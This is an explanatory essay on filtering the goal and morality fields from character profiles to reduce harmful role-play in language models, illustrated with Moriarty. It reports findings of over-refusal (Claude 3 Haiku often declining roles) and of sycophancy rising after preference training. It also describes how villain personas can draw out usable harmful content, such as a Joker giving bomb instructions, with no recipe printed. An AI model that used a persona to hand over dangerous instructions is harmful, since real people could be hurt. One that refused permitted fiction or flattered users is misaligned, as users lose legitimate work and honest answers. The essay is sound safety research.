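# Filtering character descriptions to reduce harmful role-play in language models

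## How a character description steers a language model

In role-play, a language model produces the speech and actions of a character. People use it for interactive fiction, for games and on chat services such as Character.AI, with characters ranging from saints to murderers. Before the role-play starts, the model usually receives a character profile, a written description of the character's name, temperament, relationships, aims and abilities. A villain's profile can lead the model to write things that do harm outside the story. One way to lower that risk is to remove the immoral goals and values from the profile and keep everything else. How well this can work depends on how a profile affects the model and how training has already changed the way the model plays villains.

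### From a profile to the next word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, write the step for a chat model roughly as follows:

z = f(s, u, x)

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here u is the user's message, x is the text generated so far, and s is the system prompt, which an application's developer places before the user's messages to set how the model should behave throughout. "You are a helpful assistant" is a common default. The function f is the trained model, and the second line (the softmax function) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to x and repeats the step.

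A character profile normally goes into s. It changes the model's input, and therefore the scores, but not the trained model itself. Suppose a character's line so far is "The witness will", and the three possible continuations are "testify", "rest" and "vanish". If their scores under the default prompt are 3, 2 and 0, the formula gives "vanish" a probability of 3.5%. If a crime lord's profile in the system prompt changes the scores to 2, 1 and 3, that probability rises to about 67%. The numbers are invented, but profiles do shift probabilities in this way, and the effect compounds because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

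*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts a language model with a human actor, who studies one part in advance. At any moment in a conversation, the model's output is consistent with many possible characters, and each new piece of text narrows the range. On this account, a profile works by excluding characters, so deleting a line from it widens the range again. The range still includes the characters whom the deleted line described, because omitting a goal from a profile does not rule that goal out.

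Developers have written such prompts similarly for several years. The system prompt in *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) contains the role's name, a short description, some catchphrases and an instruction to speak like the character. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a template to tell the model that it is an expert actor, name the character, and then give the profile and the scene. Their profile of Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king in *Game of Thrones*, consists of two sentences and seven traits, including "cruel", "violent" and "vain".

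*Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes simple role prompts as effective on the surface but unreliable at keeping a personality stable. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model playing a six-year-old that, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. They also told a mid-sized model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to play a student who struggles with mathematics, which had almost no effect on its score. It solved 91% of a set of school problems, compared with 92.5% when it played a strong student.

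### What a profile contains

Many profiles are free prose, but dividing them into labelled entries, or fields, helps with filtering. The most detailed scheme of this kind is in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which defines 28 fields in five dimensions. It draws on personality psychology and on 50 popular profiles written by users of the role-play program Risu AI. The examples in the table describe an imaginary baker.

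| Dimension | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Attributes (5) | name, age, gender, origin, appearance | Age: 52 |
| Personality Traits (9) | extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness; likes, dislikes; positive traits, negative traits | Extraversion: chats with every customer |
| Interpersonal Relationships (6) | behaviour in normal situations, in close relationships and in conflict; positive, negative and neutral relationships | Negative relationships: has not spoken to her brother in years |
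| Motivations (3) | goal, morality, worldview | Goal: to reopen the family shop |
| Abilities (5) | skills, education; common emotions, ability to regulate emotions, way of expressing them | Skills: pastry and bookkeeping |

The group wrote profiles for 211 characters, 109 from well-known works and 102 newly invented. A structured profile averages about 590 words and contains nearly 150 separate facts across 28 fields. A filter that deletes the goal and morality fields leaves the other 26 in place.

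The most important entries for what follows are goals, values, personality traits and abilities. A goal is a state of affairs that the character tries to bring about. A value is a standard by which the character judges what is right or permissible, and it belongs under Morality in the scheme. Two characters who both want the throne share a goal, but their values differ if only one of them would poison a child to get it. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to behave or feel in a certain way, regardless of the character's current aim. An ability is something the character can do. The fields that describe what the character wants or thinks right are called value-laden, and they are mainly Goal and Morality.

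The groups overlap. "Ruthless" may appear under negative traits, although it also implies a good deal about a person's values. The worldview group is also unclear because its one-line definition refers to the world in which the character lives, so an entry may describe either a setting or an outlook.

James Moriarty, the criminal mastermind of the Sherlock Holmes stories, is one of the characters in the group's dataset and will serve as the running example. A much shortened profile might read:

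- Name: James Moriarty.
- Goal: to run a criminal empire across London and beyond, stay invisible to the police, prove himself the cleverest man alive and eliminate anyone who threatens his organisation.
- Moral outlook: the law binds lesser people, and other lives count only as far as they are useful.
- Emotional control: stays composed under extreme pressure and turns feeling into planning.
- Skills: mathematics, long-range strategy and the management of agents who never meet him.

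The goal and emotional control paraphrase entries in the profile Jun and colleagues used. The moral outlook and skills are based on Arthur Conan Doyle's stories.

### Why alignment training works against a villain

A model goes through several stages of training before it receives any profile. Pretraining, by far the longest stage, teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model family, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. The later stages, called alignment training, teach the model to be helpful and to avoid harm. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Developers usually apply them in that order.

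In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but it trains on prompts paired with good responses and so picks up the form and manner of an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.15 million prompts for this stage, of which about 110,000 (5%) come from safety datasets.

Preference training takes a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on these pairs directly, without the separate reward model used in older methods (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Olmo 3's preference training used about 260,000 prompts, roughly a tenth of them from the safety datasets.

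In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a fixed rule to check each answer, for instance whether a maths solution is correct. The Olmo 3 team trained its chat models on a mixture of mathematics, code and general conversation.

The result is a model with a strong tendency to sound like an articulate, honest and accommodating assistant. Moriarty's profile, by contrast, calls for deceit and indifference to other people's lives. Dong and colleagues observe that when a system prompt conflicts with the assistant manner, the model often keeps that manner instead of following the prompt.

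The evidence on villains rests on scores from a judge model, a language model that researchers use to grade another model's output. A judge does not simply hand out a mark. In the procedure of Yi and colleagues it lists each point where the words or actions contradict the profile and rates its severity from 1 to 5, after which a formula gives the score:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest single severity, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A Moriarty who speaks ten times, with one lapse of severity 2 and another of severity 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7. The score measures fidelity, the match between the performance and the original profile, not whether the text is harmful.

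Across the models Yi and colleagues examined, average fidelity fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and the models did worst on traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative". Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Their comparison of finished models fits that explanation but cannot rule out that villains are harder to write.

Jun and colleagues came closer to identifying the cause by testing a single model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, after each stage of alignment training. The model played all three characters in each 18-turn scene, and OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judge. The table gives the fidelity scores, where higher is better. In "immoral" scenes, at least two of the three characters are immoral.

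| Model after | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| Preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

The gap after supervised fine-tuning was not statistically significant. Preference training roughly halved the villains' fidelity and slightly raised that of the moral characters. Reinforcement learning recovered little of the loss. In a separate check on two other models, human raters also scored the immoral characters lower, though only one person rated each sample.

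It is not entirely clear why preference training should have this effect. Jun and colleagues suggest that it favours benign responses, but in much of the Olmo 3 preference data the chosen response came from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model, so the pairs differ more in writing quality than in conduct. The Olmo 3 team's own safety score for the same 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during this stage, which suggests that a model can become worse at playing villains without becoming safer by the usual tests.

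*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a parallel case, the habit of agreeing with users, through the training stages of a smaller Olmo 3 model. The rate of such agreement more than doubled after preference training and persisted through reinforcement learning. Preference training can evidently shift behaviour that nobody set out to change, and weaker portrayals of villains may be another by-product of a stronger assistant manner. This is a conjecture, and the comparison of stages covers only one model family. Jun and colleagues add that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may make them harder to play regardless of alignment training.

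The same group found that performance fell most steeply when the immoral content was in fields such as Goal and Morality. A filter would delete the lines that an aligned model already follows least well, so it may change such a model's behavior less than the text of the profile suggests.

### Filtering the profile

A filter applied to Moriarty's description removes his goal and moral outlook and keeps his name, composure and skills. The shortened text is the filtered profile, and the entries left in it are the residual traits. The developer replaces the original profile in the system prompt with the filtered one and changes nothing else, so the method needs no new training and works with any model that accepts a system prompt. Jun and colleagues built the best-documented filter of this kind for the opposite purpose, to make models play villains more faithfully. They compare the model's scores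 under the full and filtered profiles during generation, a technique called contrastive decoding.

Filtering character descriptions to reduce harm raises three questions. The first is what to remove, since composure under pressure is useful to both a surgeon and a murderer, and the same sentence may describe it in either. The second is what the remaining text still conveys. A model whose training text included Conan Doyle's stories may infer the criminal empire from the name "James Moriarty" alone. The third is what the story loses, since a Moriarty with no particular goals has no reason to oppose Sherlock Holmes.

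## What counts as harmful role-play, and how it is measured

People use "harmful role-play" to mean at least four things: wrongdoing in a story, usable instructions in a character's voice, abuse aimed at the user or at a group of people, and influence that builds up over a long conversation. These have different causes, so a filter that deletes Moriarty's goal and moral outlook could reduce one without affecting another.

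### Four kinds of harm

Crime fiction routinely depicts wrongdoing. Moriarty lies to the police, threatens Holmes and orders a murder, and his victims are all fictional. Such scenes may distress some readers or be unsuitable for children, but they do not give anyone the means to commit a crime.

Usable instructions, such as a working recipe for an explosive, are as dangerous in a villain's monologue as in a manual. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a villain speaking with and without such instructions. A model plays the Joker, the villain of the Batman stories. When a user asks about the resources his plan requires, he explains how to make a bomb. The user then asks whom he is trying to scare, and he replies that an explosion would remind a boring city how fragile its rules are. This second reply reveals his motives and advances the plot without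 giving instructions anyone could use.

Tang and colleagues label the first reply harmful and the second aggressive, and count neither as safe. A filter would delete the Joker's values, which are the direct source of the speech about the city, but it cannot remove the chemical knowledge behind the recipe, because the model acquired that in training.

Characters who are not villains can also produce abuse. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) includes a reply in which ChatGPT, playing Julius Caesar, calls a country a land of barbarians with lazy and corrupt people. Another persona, "Kai from Japan", dismisses optimists as naive and deluded. The insults are in character, but they target real groups, and a user may belong to one of them.

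Gradual influence is the hardest of the four to detect in a transcript. A character might make a user more dependent on the conversation, or make cruelty seem normal, over hundreds of messages that are each unobjectionable on their own. Jun and colleagues describe evaluating these persuasive and normalizing effects as an open problem.

A filter most directly affects depicted wrongdoing. If the profile no longer mentions a criminal empire or contempt for other lives, the model will probably write fewer threats and murders. But the case for intervening is also weakest for this kind of content, at least for adults, who often choose crime fiction because they want to read about crime.

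Filtering is less likely to prevent usable instructions. Deleting the goal of bombing a city removes the character's reason to discuss explosives and may keep the conversation from drifting there. Tang and colleagues find that villains become more dangerous when the user's request fits the villain's character, which gives some reason to expect filtering to help. But a user can still ask directly how to make explosives, and a character whose Skills field lists chemistry remains a plausible person to ask.

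Whether the filter prevents abuse depends largely on where the hostility comes from. If the Morality field describes a nation as subhuman, the filter deletes it. Hostility may survive if it comes from a personality trait such as "contemptuous" or from the model's own idea of how Caesar talked. The filter may also miss gradual influence. It would catch an explicit aim to isolate the user from friends, but the profile of a devoted, flattering companion may contain no field that anyone would call immoral.

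These are inferences from how profiles work. Testing them would require measures that distinguish the four kinds of harm, and most measures in common use do not.

### Instruments that grade the portrayal

Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, evaluate role-play through an interview. GPT-4o reads a persona, selects suitable settings from a list of 150 and writes ten questions for each of five tasks. The model under evaluation answers in character. Two judge models then grade each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a sample answer for every grade, and the final score is the average. The five rubrics are:

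- Expected Action: whether the character does what such a person would sensibly do in the setting.
- Action Justification: whether the character explains an action in a way that fits the persona.
- Linguistic Habits: whether vocabulary, tone and style suit the persona.
- Persona Consistency: whether the character keeps to the description under direct questioning.
- Toxicity Control: whether the answer remains appropriate when the question tries to provoke a toxic one.

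The first four give higher scores for resembling the persona, while Toxicity Control gives higher scores for restraint. These aims hardly conflict for most of the personas. The published examples include a retired nurse who volunteers in a hospice and a chef who collects vintage cars. The closest to a villain is a "shallow-minded" college dropout who hates Native American history.

The conflict is severe for Moriarty. Suppose a chilling performance scores 5 on each of the four portrayal rubrics and 1 on Toxicity Control, for an average of 4.2. A milder Moriarty who scores 4 on each portrayal rubric and 5 on Toxicity Control has the same average. A filter could turn the first performance into the second without changing the overall score, so anyone using PersonaGym to evaluate a filter needs to report the rubrics separately.

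Toxicity Control scores also leave little room for improvement. Nine of the ten models that Samuel and colleagues evaluated averaged above 4.6. One of these, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 4.94, but it refused to play its role 8.5 times as often as the model with the next highest refusal rate, and it scored only 2.47 on Action Justification. A high Toxicity Control score can therefore mean that the model refused to play the role. Automatic scores also agreed weakly with human scores in some cases. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between the two was 0.50 on Toxicity Control, its lowest on any rubric. This may be because nearly all of its answers received top marks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

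CoSER, by contrast, evaluates whole scenes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, extracted dialogue from 771 well-known books and asked models to act out the same situations. One model plays every character in turn, another chooses who speaks next, and a third describes the surroundings, for up to 20 turns. A judge model compares the result with the original dialogue and rates each flaw on the same severity scale that Yi and colleagues use. The score for each dimension is

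s = 100 − 5V + 1.5n

where V is the sum of the severities and n is the number of messages. The last term offsets the fact that longer scenes give the judge more chances to find a fault. An 18-message scene with flaws of severity 2, 3 and 4 scores 100 − 45 + 27 = 82.

The judge applies this formula to four dimensions. Anthropomorphism is whether the characters behave like people, character fidelity is whether they match their profiles, and storyline quality is whether the scene develops naturally. The fourth, storyline consistency, is whether the characters react as they do in the book. Jun and colleagues wrote new scenes for their characters and used only the first three dimensions.

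None of the dimensions concerns safety. One of the listed flaws is behaving like a "helpful AI assistant", for instance by moralizing or giving in too easily when the character would not. A model playing Moriarty would lose points for lecturing his agents on respect for the law, but not for giving them accurate bomb instructions, provided that these suited him and the scene. The judge also does not see the characters' private thoughts, which the models write too, so malice that appears only there does not affect the score.

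CoSER's results depend considerably on the judge. Three people graded seven models on a sample of 60 scenes, and Wang and colleagues measured how often each automatic method agreed with the graders' preferences between models. GPT-4o, which Jun and colleagues also used as their judge, agreed 68.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 77.5%. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap with the book's dialogue, reached 75.3%. The graders also rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet well above GPT-4o, whereas the GPT-4o judge ranked GPT-4o above Claude.

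Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *ACTOR* (2026) ran CoSER with a newer judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, and compared models only within its own set-up, not against the original scores. A study of filtering would likewise have to use the same judge for the full and filtered profiles, and give that judge the original profile in both cases. A judge given only the filtered profile would rate a Moriarty with no interest in crime as a faithful portrayal.

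### Instruments that grade safety

Llama Guard is a family of language models that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. Jun and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 4 on their CoSER scenes. They split each scene into single utterances, gave the classifier the preceding turns as context, and ignored flags from categories unrelated to content.

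It flagged 0.30% of immoral characters' utterances with Qwen3-8B and 0.22% with Mistral-Small, compared with 0.08% and 0% for moral characters. Even when the group amplified the villains' immoral traits, the rate stayed below 0.7%.

Rates this low make it hard to show that a filter works. If filtering halved the rate from 0.30% to 0.15%, a study would need roughly 15,000 utterances under each profile to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes utterances are independent, which is optimistic for lines from the same scene.

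The rates may be low because villains in these scenes mostly produce depicted wrongdoing, which the classifier does not flag. The models were talking only to one another, so the rates are weak evidence about whether a user could obtain usable instructions, and they cannot reflect abuse of a user. Jun and colleagues warn that a malicious user could steer an immoral character toward harmful ends. The classifier also scores one utterance at a time, so it misses influence that accumulates over many.

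SafetyBench, by contrast, is a set of multiple-choice questions. Tang and colleagues used seven of its categories, which cover offensiveness, bias, illegal activities, ethics, physical health, mental health, and the protection of privacy and property. For example, the model might read a short exchange and judge whether the reply is offensive. The score reflects how often the model chooses correctly.

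SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognise an offensive remark, but a model that can do so may still write such remarks for a character. It could therefore score well and still play a very abusive Moriarty, and a filter could make Moriarty's dialogue much milder without changing the model's answers on the benchmark.

The instrument is more informative about the effects of training. Tang and colleagues marked 21 of the 95 characters in a role-play dataset as villains and trained versions of Llama-3-8B on data containing 0 to 50% villains' dialogue. As that share rose, the model scored worse on offensiveness and bias but became better at reproducing characters' knowledge and style. Learning villains' lines evidently affected the model's judgement more generally. These results don't show whether a villain's profile in the system prompt has a similar effect, because a prompt doesn't change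 the trained model.

The main comparison of methods reports results only for offensiveness and bias, the two categories that conflicted most with role-play quality. It omits illegal activities, the category closest to the Joker's bomb-making lesson. An improvement in the reported safety score is therefore mainly evidence about abuse and prejudice, and much weaker evidence about dangerous instructions.

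### One threat, four verdicts

Suppose Moriarty tells Holmes, "Leave London by Friday, or the doctor will not live to see Saturday." The threat is in character and harms nobody outside the story. The table shows how each instrument would probably score this line and a speech in which Moriarty gives working instructions for a bomb. The entries follow from the scoring rules and the results above, not from an experiment with these lines.

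| Instrument | What it grades | The threat | The bomb instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaGym | Answers to interview questions | Good for the four portrayal rubrics, bad for Toxicity Control | Unclear, since accurate instructions need not sound toxic |
| CoSER | A whole scene | Good portrayal | No penalty if they suit the character and scene |
| Llama Guard | Single utterances in context | Probably passes, given the low rates for villains | Probably flagged |
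| SafetyBench | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Not graded | Not graded |

Under Tang and colleagues' own labels, an aggressive speech is a fault even when it contains nothing usable. A developer whose filter removes the threat can therefore report a safety gain on one measure and a loss of quality on another. Of the four instruments, only Llama Guard is likely to rate the instructions as more harmful than the threat, as they would be outside the story. To find out whether filtering reduces the real-world danger from such instructions, a study would need to have users ask the villain for them and check whether the answers work.

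### Where providers draw the line

The companies that run these systems generally permit dark fiction for adults and mainly restrict content that could cause harm outside the story. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, allowed violent and otherwise sensitive material in creative contexts. They did not allow detailed, actionable steps for seriously harming people, on the grounds that such steps are dangerous wherever they appear. A model playing the Joker could therefore give his speech about the city but not his recipe.

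Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so a character's lie in a role-play set up by the user does not count as Claude lying. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose values stay the same from part to part. A business that builds on Claude may give it a persona but may not use that persona to make it abandon its principles. The safeguard is therefore meant to be the model's values rather than limits on the character's description, which can remain as villainous as the story needs.

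The rules for minors are stricter. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenage users that exclude first-person violent or sexual role-play, even when it is not graphic and even when the user presents it as fiction. These principles may exclude a threatening Moriarty who is acceptable for an adult.

Character.AI, whose users write many of its characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The company cited questions from regulators and news reports about what teenagers might encounter, and about how open-ended chat might affect them even if content controls worked perfectly. A profile filter is a content control, so it would do little to address the second concern, which is about gradual influence.

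## How a filter decides what to remove and what to keep

Jun and colleagues at Chung-Ang University in Seoul published a rule for deciding which parts of a character profile a filter should delete. They also described how they wrote the 211 profiles they designed it for.

The filter's decisions depend entirely on how those profiles are worded, so their origin matters. The well-known characters come from 34 films, series, games and similar works. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, condensed a page from the fan-written encyclopaedia Fandom into the 28 fields. The invented characters started as random combinations of age, occupation, temperament and other variables. Claude rejected the incoherent combinations, another model wrote stories about the rest, and Claude summarised those stories in the same format. Claude also filtered and normalised harmful material, so the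 villain profiles in this dataset may be milder than those that users write.

### The procedure

The filter keeps or deletes whole fields, in five steps:

1. Take the full profile of 28 fields.
2. Set aside the five Personal Attributes (name, age, gender, origin and appearance), which always stay.
3. Run a text classifier called MoralBERT on each of the other 23 fields.
4. Delete every field that MoralBERT classifies as immoral.
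5. Count how many of the 23 remain. If there are fewer than six, restore fields from a fixed fallback list.

In symbols, with F for the set of all fields, P for the Personal Attributes and M for the classifier:

D = {f ∈ F \ P : M(f) = immoral}

filtered profile = (F \ D) ∪ R

D contains the deleted fields and R the restored ones. R is empty when at least six of the 23 remain.

The filter restores fields from the fallback list only after deleting at least 18 of the 23, which can happen because almost all of a profile is immoral or because the classifier mislabels much of it. A nearly empty profile barely describes a character, and Jun and colleagues found that one containing only the Personal Attributes served their purpose poorly. The fallback list has ten entries: extraversion, neuroticism, openness, positive traits, behaviour in conflict, skills, education, and the separate lists of positive,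 negative and neutral relationships.

A field averages about 21 words and often contains several claims. If the filter deletes a field because of one claim, it also deletes the others. MoralBERT also classifies each field separately, so the Morality entry does not affect how it classifies the Goal entry.

### What MoralBERT detects

In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to detect moral concerns in social media posts. The labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into a few basic concerns, each with a virtue and a vice: Care and Harm, Fairness and Cheating, Loyalty and Betrayal, Authority and Subversion, Purity and Degradation, and a later addition, Liberty and Oppression. Each of the twelve labels has its own model, which predicts whether the label applies to a text.

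The training data consisted of 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit posts and 1,509 Facebook posts, all labelled by hand. The tweets cover topics such as Hurricane Sandy, the 2016 US election and Black Lives Matter. The Reddit posts cover politics and everyday moral dilemmas, and the Facebook posts cover vaccination.

Character profiles are similar in length to the texts MoralBERT was trained on. The model accepts up to 150 tokens, which is ample for most profile fields. A Morality field may also share vocabulary with online moral arguments, but a Skills field or a list of relationships probably resembles nothing in the training data.

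A more serious problem is that the Harm label marks texts that express concern about harm. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, presents the labelled tweets. It defines a virtue as a concern with what people should do and a vice as a concern with what people should not do. Harm is one of the vices, and *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) defines the label as "Refrain from harming others".

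One tweet in the data calls people who sell war to young men as an adventure "cruel monsters". Human annotators labelled it Harm, Cheating and Oppression, and MoralBERT labelled it Harm, Cheating and Betrayal. These labels reasonably describe what the tweet is about, but its writer is condemning cruelty.

A filter that treats every vice label as a sign of immorality could delete a hero's values. Suppose Sherlock Holmes's Morality field reads "loathes blackmailers, who torture their victims for money". The sentence expresses concern about harm and exploitation, so it may well get two vice labels. Moriarty's belief that other lives matter only as far as they are useful expresses no such concern, so it might get none.

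Jun and colleagues do not specify how they convert MoralBERT's labels into the single label "immoral". The MoralBERT web app, released by the developers' research centre at Queen Mary University of London (C4DM, 2024), returns a probability for each of ten moral categories. Anyone who builds a filter on such output must choose which categories count and set a probability threshold.

The annotators of the Reddit posts recorded which moral foundation each post involved, but not whether it concerned the virtue or the vice. To decide between the two, Preniqi and colleagues used VADER, a tool that scores how positive or negative a text sounds. Tone is unreliable for classifying a villain's profile, which may describe cruelty in admiring terms.

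MoralBERT's accuracy also drops on unfamiliar kinds of text. The usual measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that have the label, and recall (R) is the share of texts with the label that the classifier flags. If both are 0.48, F1 is also 0.48. About half the texts the classifier flags don't have the label, and it misses about half the texts that do.

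The table gives F1 scores for the vice labels, which a filter would presumably rely on most. The first column shows scores on posts of the same kinds as the training data, and the second shows scores on Facebook posts after training only on tweets and Reddit posts. The third column is from *Automatic Detection of Moral Values in Music Lyrics* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) and shows how a version trained on social media scored on 200 real song lyrics.

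| Label | Familiar kinds of post | Unfamiliar Facebook posts | Song lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Cheating | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Betrayal | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Subversion | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Degradation | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Average of all ten labels | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

F1 also depends on how common a label is, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the lyrics results give some reason for optimism, because lyrics are creative writing and MoralBERT found harm in them about as well as in familiar posts. The drop on Facebook posts is more worrying because those posts are closer to the training data than a character profile is. According to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), such drops tend to occur even between social media datasets, because their mix of moral values differs.

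Using a larger model is not enough to solve the problem. GPT-4, without special training, scored 0.25 on the same Facebook posts. The people who labelled the posts also disagreed often, so the categories are part of the difficulty.

Small error rates add up when a filter makes many decisions about each profile. Suppose the filter deletes any field with at least one vice label, and each of the six vice detectors wrongly flags 2% of harmless fields. If the errors are independent, a harmless field has an 11% chance of deletion (1 − 0.98⁶), and a profile with 23 harmless fields loses between two and three of them on average. The 2% figure is hypothetical, and MoralBERT's true error rate on profiles may be higher or lower.

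One remedy is to train a classifier on the kind of text it will filter. For the lyrics study, GPT-4 wrote 2,721 songs, each expressing chosen moral values. Training on these songs alone raised average F1 slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45. A developer could generate profile fields the same way, but labeling them by how the character behaves would work better than labeling them by which moral concern the text mentions.

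A developer could also delete the same fields, such as Goal and Morality, from every profile without using a classifier. Jun and colleagues tried a variant that removes all the fields where immoral content most affects the portrayal, whatever they say about a particular character. A fixed list is predictable and easy to check, but it also deletes descriptions of heroes' principles and leaves in any cruelty described in other fields.

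### How the study sorted its characters

Jun and colleagues used a different tool, GPT-4o, to decide which characters count as immoral. It rated each whole profile from 1 to 10. The 105 characters with scores of 5 or below formed the immoral group, and the other 106 formed the moral group. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to judge only the values and nature described in the profile and to ignore the character's role in the original story.

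The group then sampled 20 profiles from each side, and three graduate students labelled them independently. The table compares their majority vote with GPT-4o's labels for the whole profile and for four of its five dimensions.

| Part of the profile | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Motivations | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Interpersonal Relationships | 0.90 | 0.80 |
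| Personality Traits | 0.875 | 0.744 |
| Abilities | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With equal numbers of moral and immoral profiles, pₑ is 0.50, so an observed agreement of 0.90 gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

These are good results for a small sample. Agreement in 36 of 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%. The lowest figure is for Abilities, the dimension that includes both Moriarty's composure and his skills. It is harder for both people and models to call an ability immoral than to call a goal immoral.

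This check covers only GPT-4o. Jun and colleagues report no comparable check that MoralBERT, which determines what the filter deletes, classifies fields correctly. Someone building a safety filter might prefer to use a GPT-4o-style rating for the deletions too, since it is a direct judgment of how moral the content is. They would still need people to check the ratings on their own character profiles.

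GPT-4o also rated individual fields, with instructions to choose a score of about 4 to 6 when the evidence in a field is missing or unclear. The boundary between immoral and moral lies between 5 and 6, so an empty field may count as either. These instructions need adjusting before anyone reuses them.

For the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, the instructions are to rate how strongly the character shows the trait, from very low to very high. If the same boundary applies, a shy character counts as "immoral" for scoring low on extraversion, and a calm character for scoring low on neuroticism. This affects the fallback list, which includes three of the Big Five.

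### Moriarty and the cool scoundrel

Jun and colleagues describe the filter's decisions on two of Moriarty's fields. One is his goal, which the filter deletes. In the full version, this goal includes proving his superiority, gaining wealth and power, and eliminating his "intellectual equal". Most of this is plainly criminal. The wish to prove his superiority is not, and a harmless character could share it, but the filter removes it too because it is in the same field.

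The filter keeps the field about the character's ability to regulate his emotions. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that this ability may help him commit his crimes, but argue that the text describes emotional control and not an immoral value, goal or worldview.

Immanuel Kant considers the same trait in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:394). He grants that self-control and calm reflection are useful for many purposes and can even seem to be part of a person's inner worth. But he denies that they are good without qualification, because they can become extremely evil in someone without a good will. He writes that a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes.

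One could object to keeping the field because Moriarty's composure helps him plan a murder and carry it out without mistakes. A filter meant to remove whatever makes a character dangerous would delete it. But a villain can also use mathematics, education, patience, charm and courage, so the filter would have to delete those too, leaving little in the descriptions of most villains or heroes.

But Kant's argument also supports keeping the field, since the will behind the coolness is what makes it dangerous. If the filter has removed Moriarty's aims and values, the composure that remains could belong to a surgeon. Keeping the field is therefore reasonable if deleting the other fields works, but much less so if the model can reconstruct the criminal aims from what is left.

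The retained field makes that reconstruction easier because it mentions an oscillating movement of the head as a possible release of tension. In Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", Holmes describes Moriarty's face as forever swaying from side to side like a reptile's. A moral classifier is unlikely to flag this habit, but a model trained on the stories can identify Moriarty from it almost as easily as from his name.

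One practical test is whether a sentence from a villain's description would be unremarkable in a decent person's profile. Composure under pressure and skill in mathematics and long-range strategy pass, while the villain's moral outlook fails. "The management of agents who never meet him" is less clear, since it would suit a wartime spymaster but few other decent people. The test separates traits that are bad in themselves from those that become bad only in combination, but it doesn't measure danger.

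### Ambition, gang loyalty and the antihero

A filter that judges fields one at a time can misjudge ambition. A usurper and a rightful heir may both have the goal "to take the throne". MoralBERT has no label for ambition. The closest is probably Subversion, which concerns challenges to authority, but it would fit a rebel against a tyrant as well as the usurper. These characters differ in whether they would murder a rival, which belongs in the Morality field.

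If the filter deletes a character's willingness to use harmful methods but keeps the goal, the profile describes an ambitious character but not the methods. This is probably a good outcome for harm reduction, because an aligned model tends to choose mild methods when the profile does not call for others. Deleting the ambition as well would add little safety and would remove the character's reason to act, which the plot depends on.

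Loyalty to a gang is harder to filter. The dataset includes three characters from *Peaky Blinders*, a series about a Birmingham crime family, and one of their profiles might contain "would die for his brothers". Hoover and colleagues define Loyalty as putting one's own group first, whatever it does. Loyalty counts as a virtue, so the filter would probably keep the entry, even though the same loyalty may lead the character to intimidate a witness when his brothers ask.

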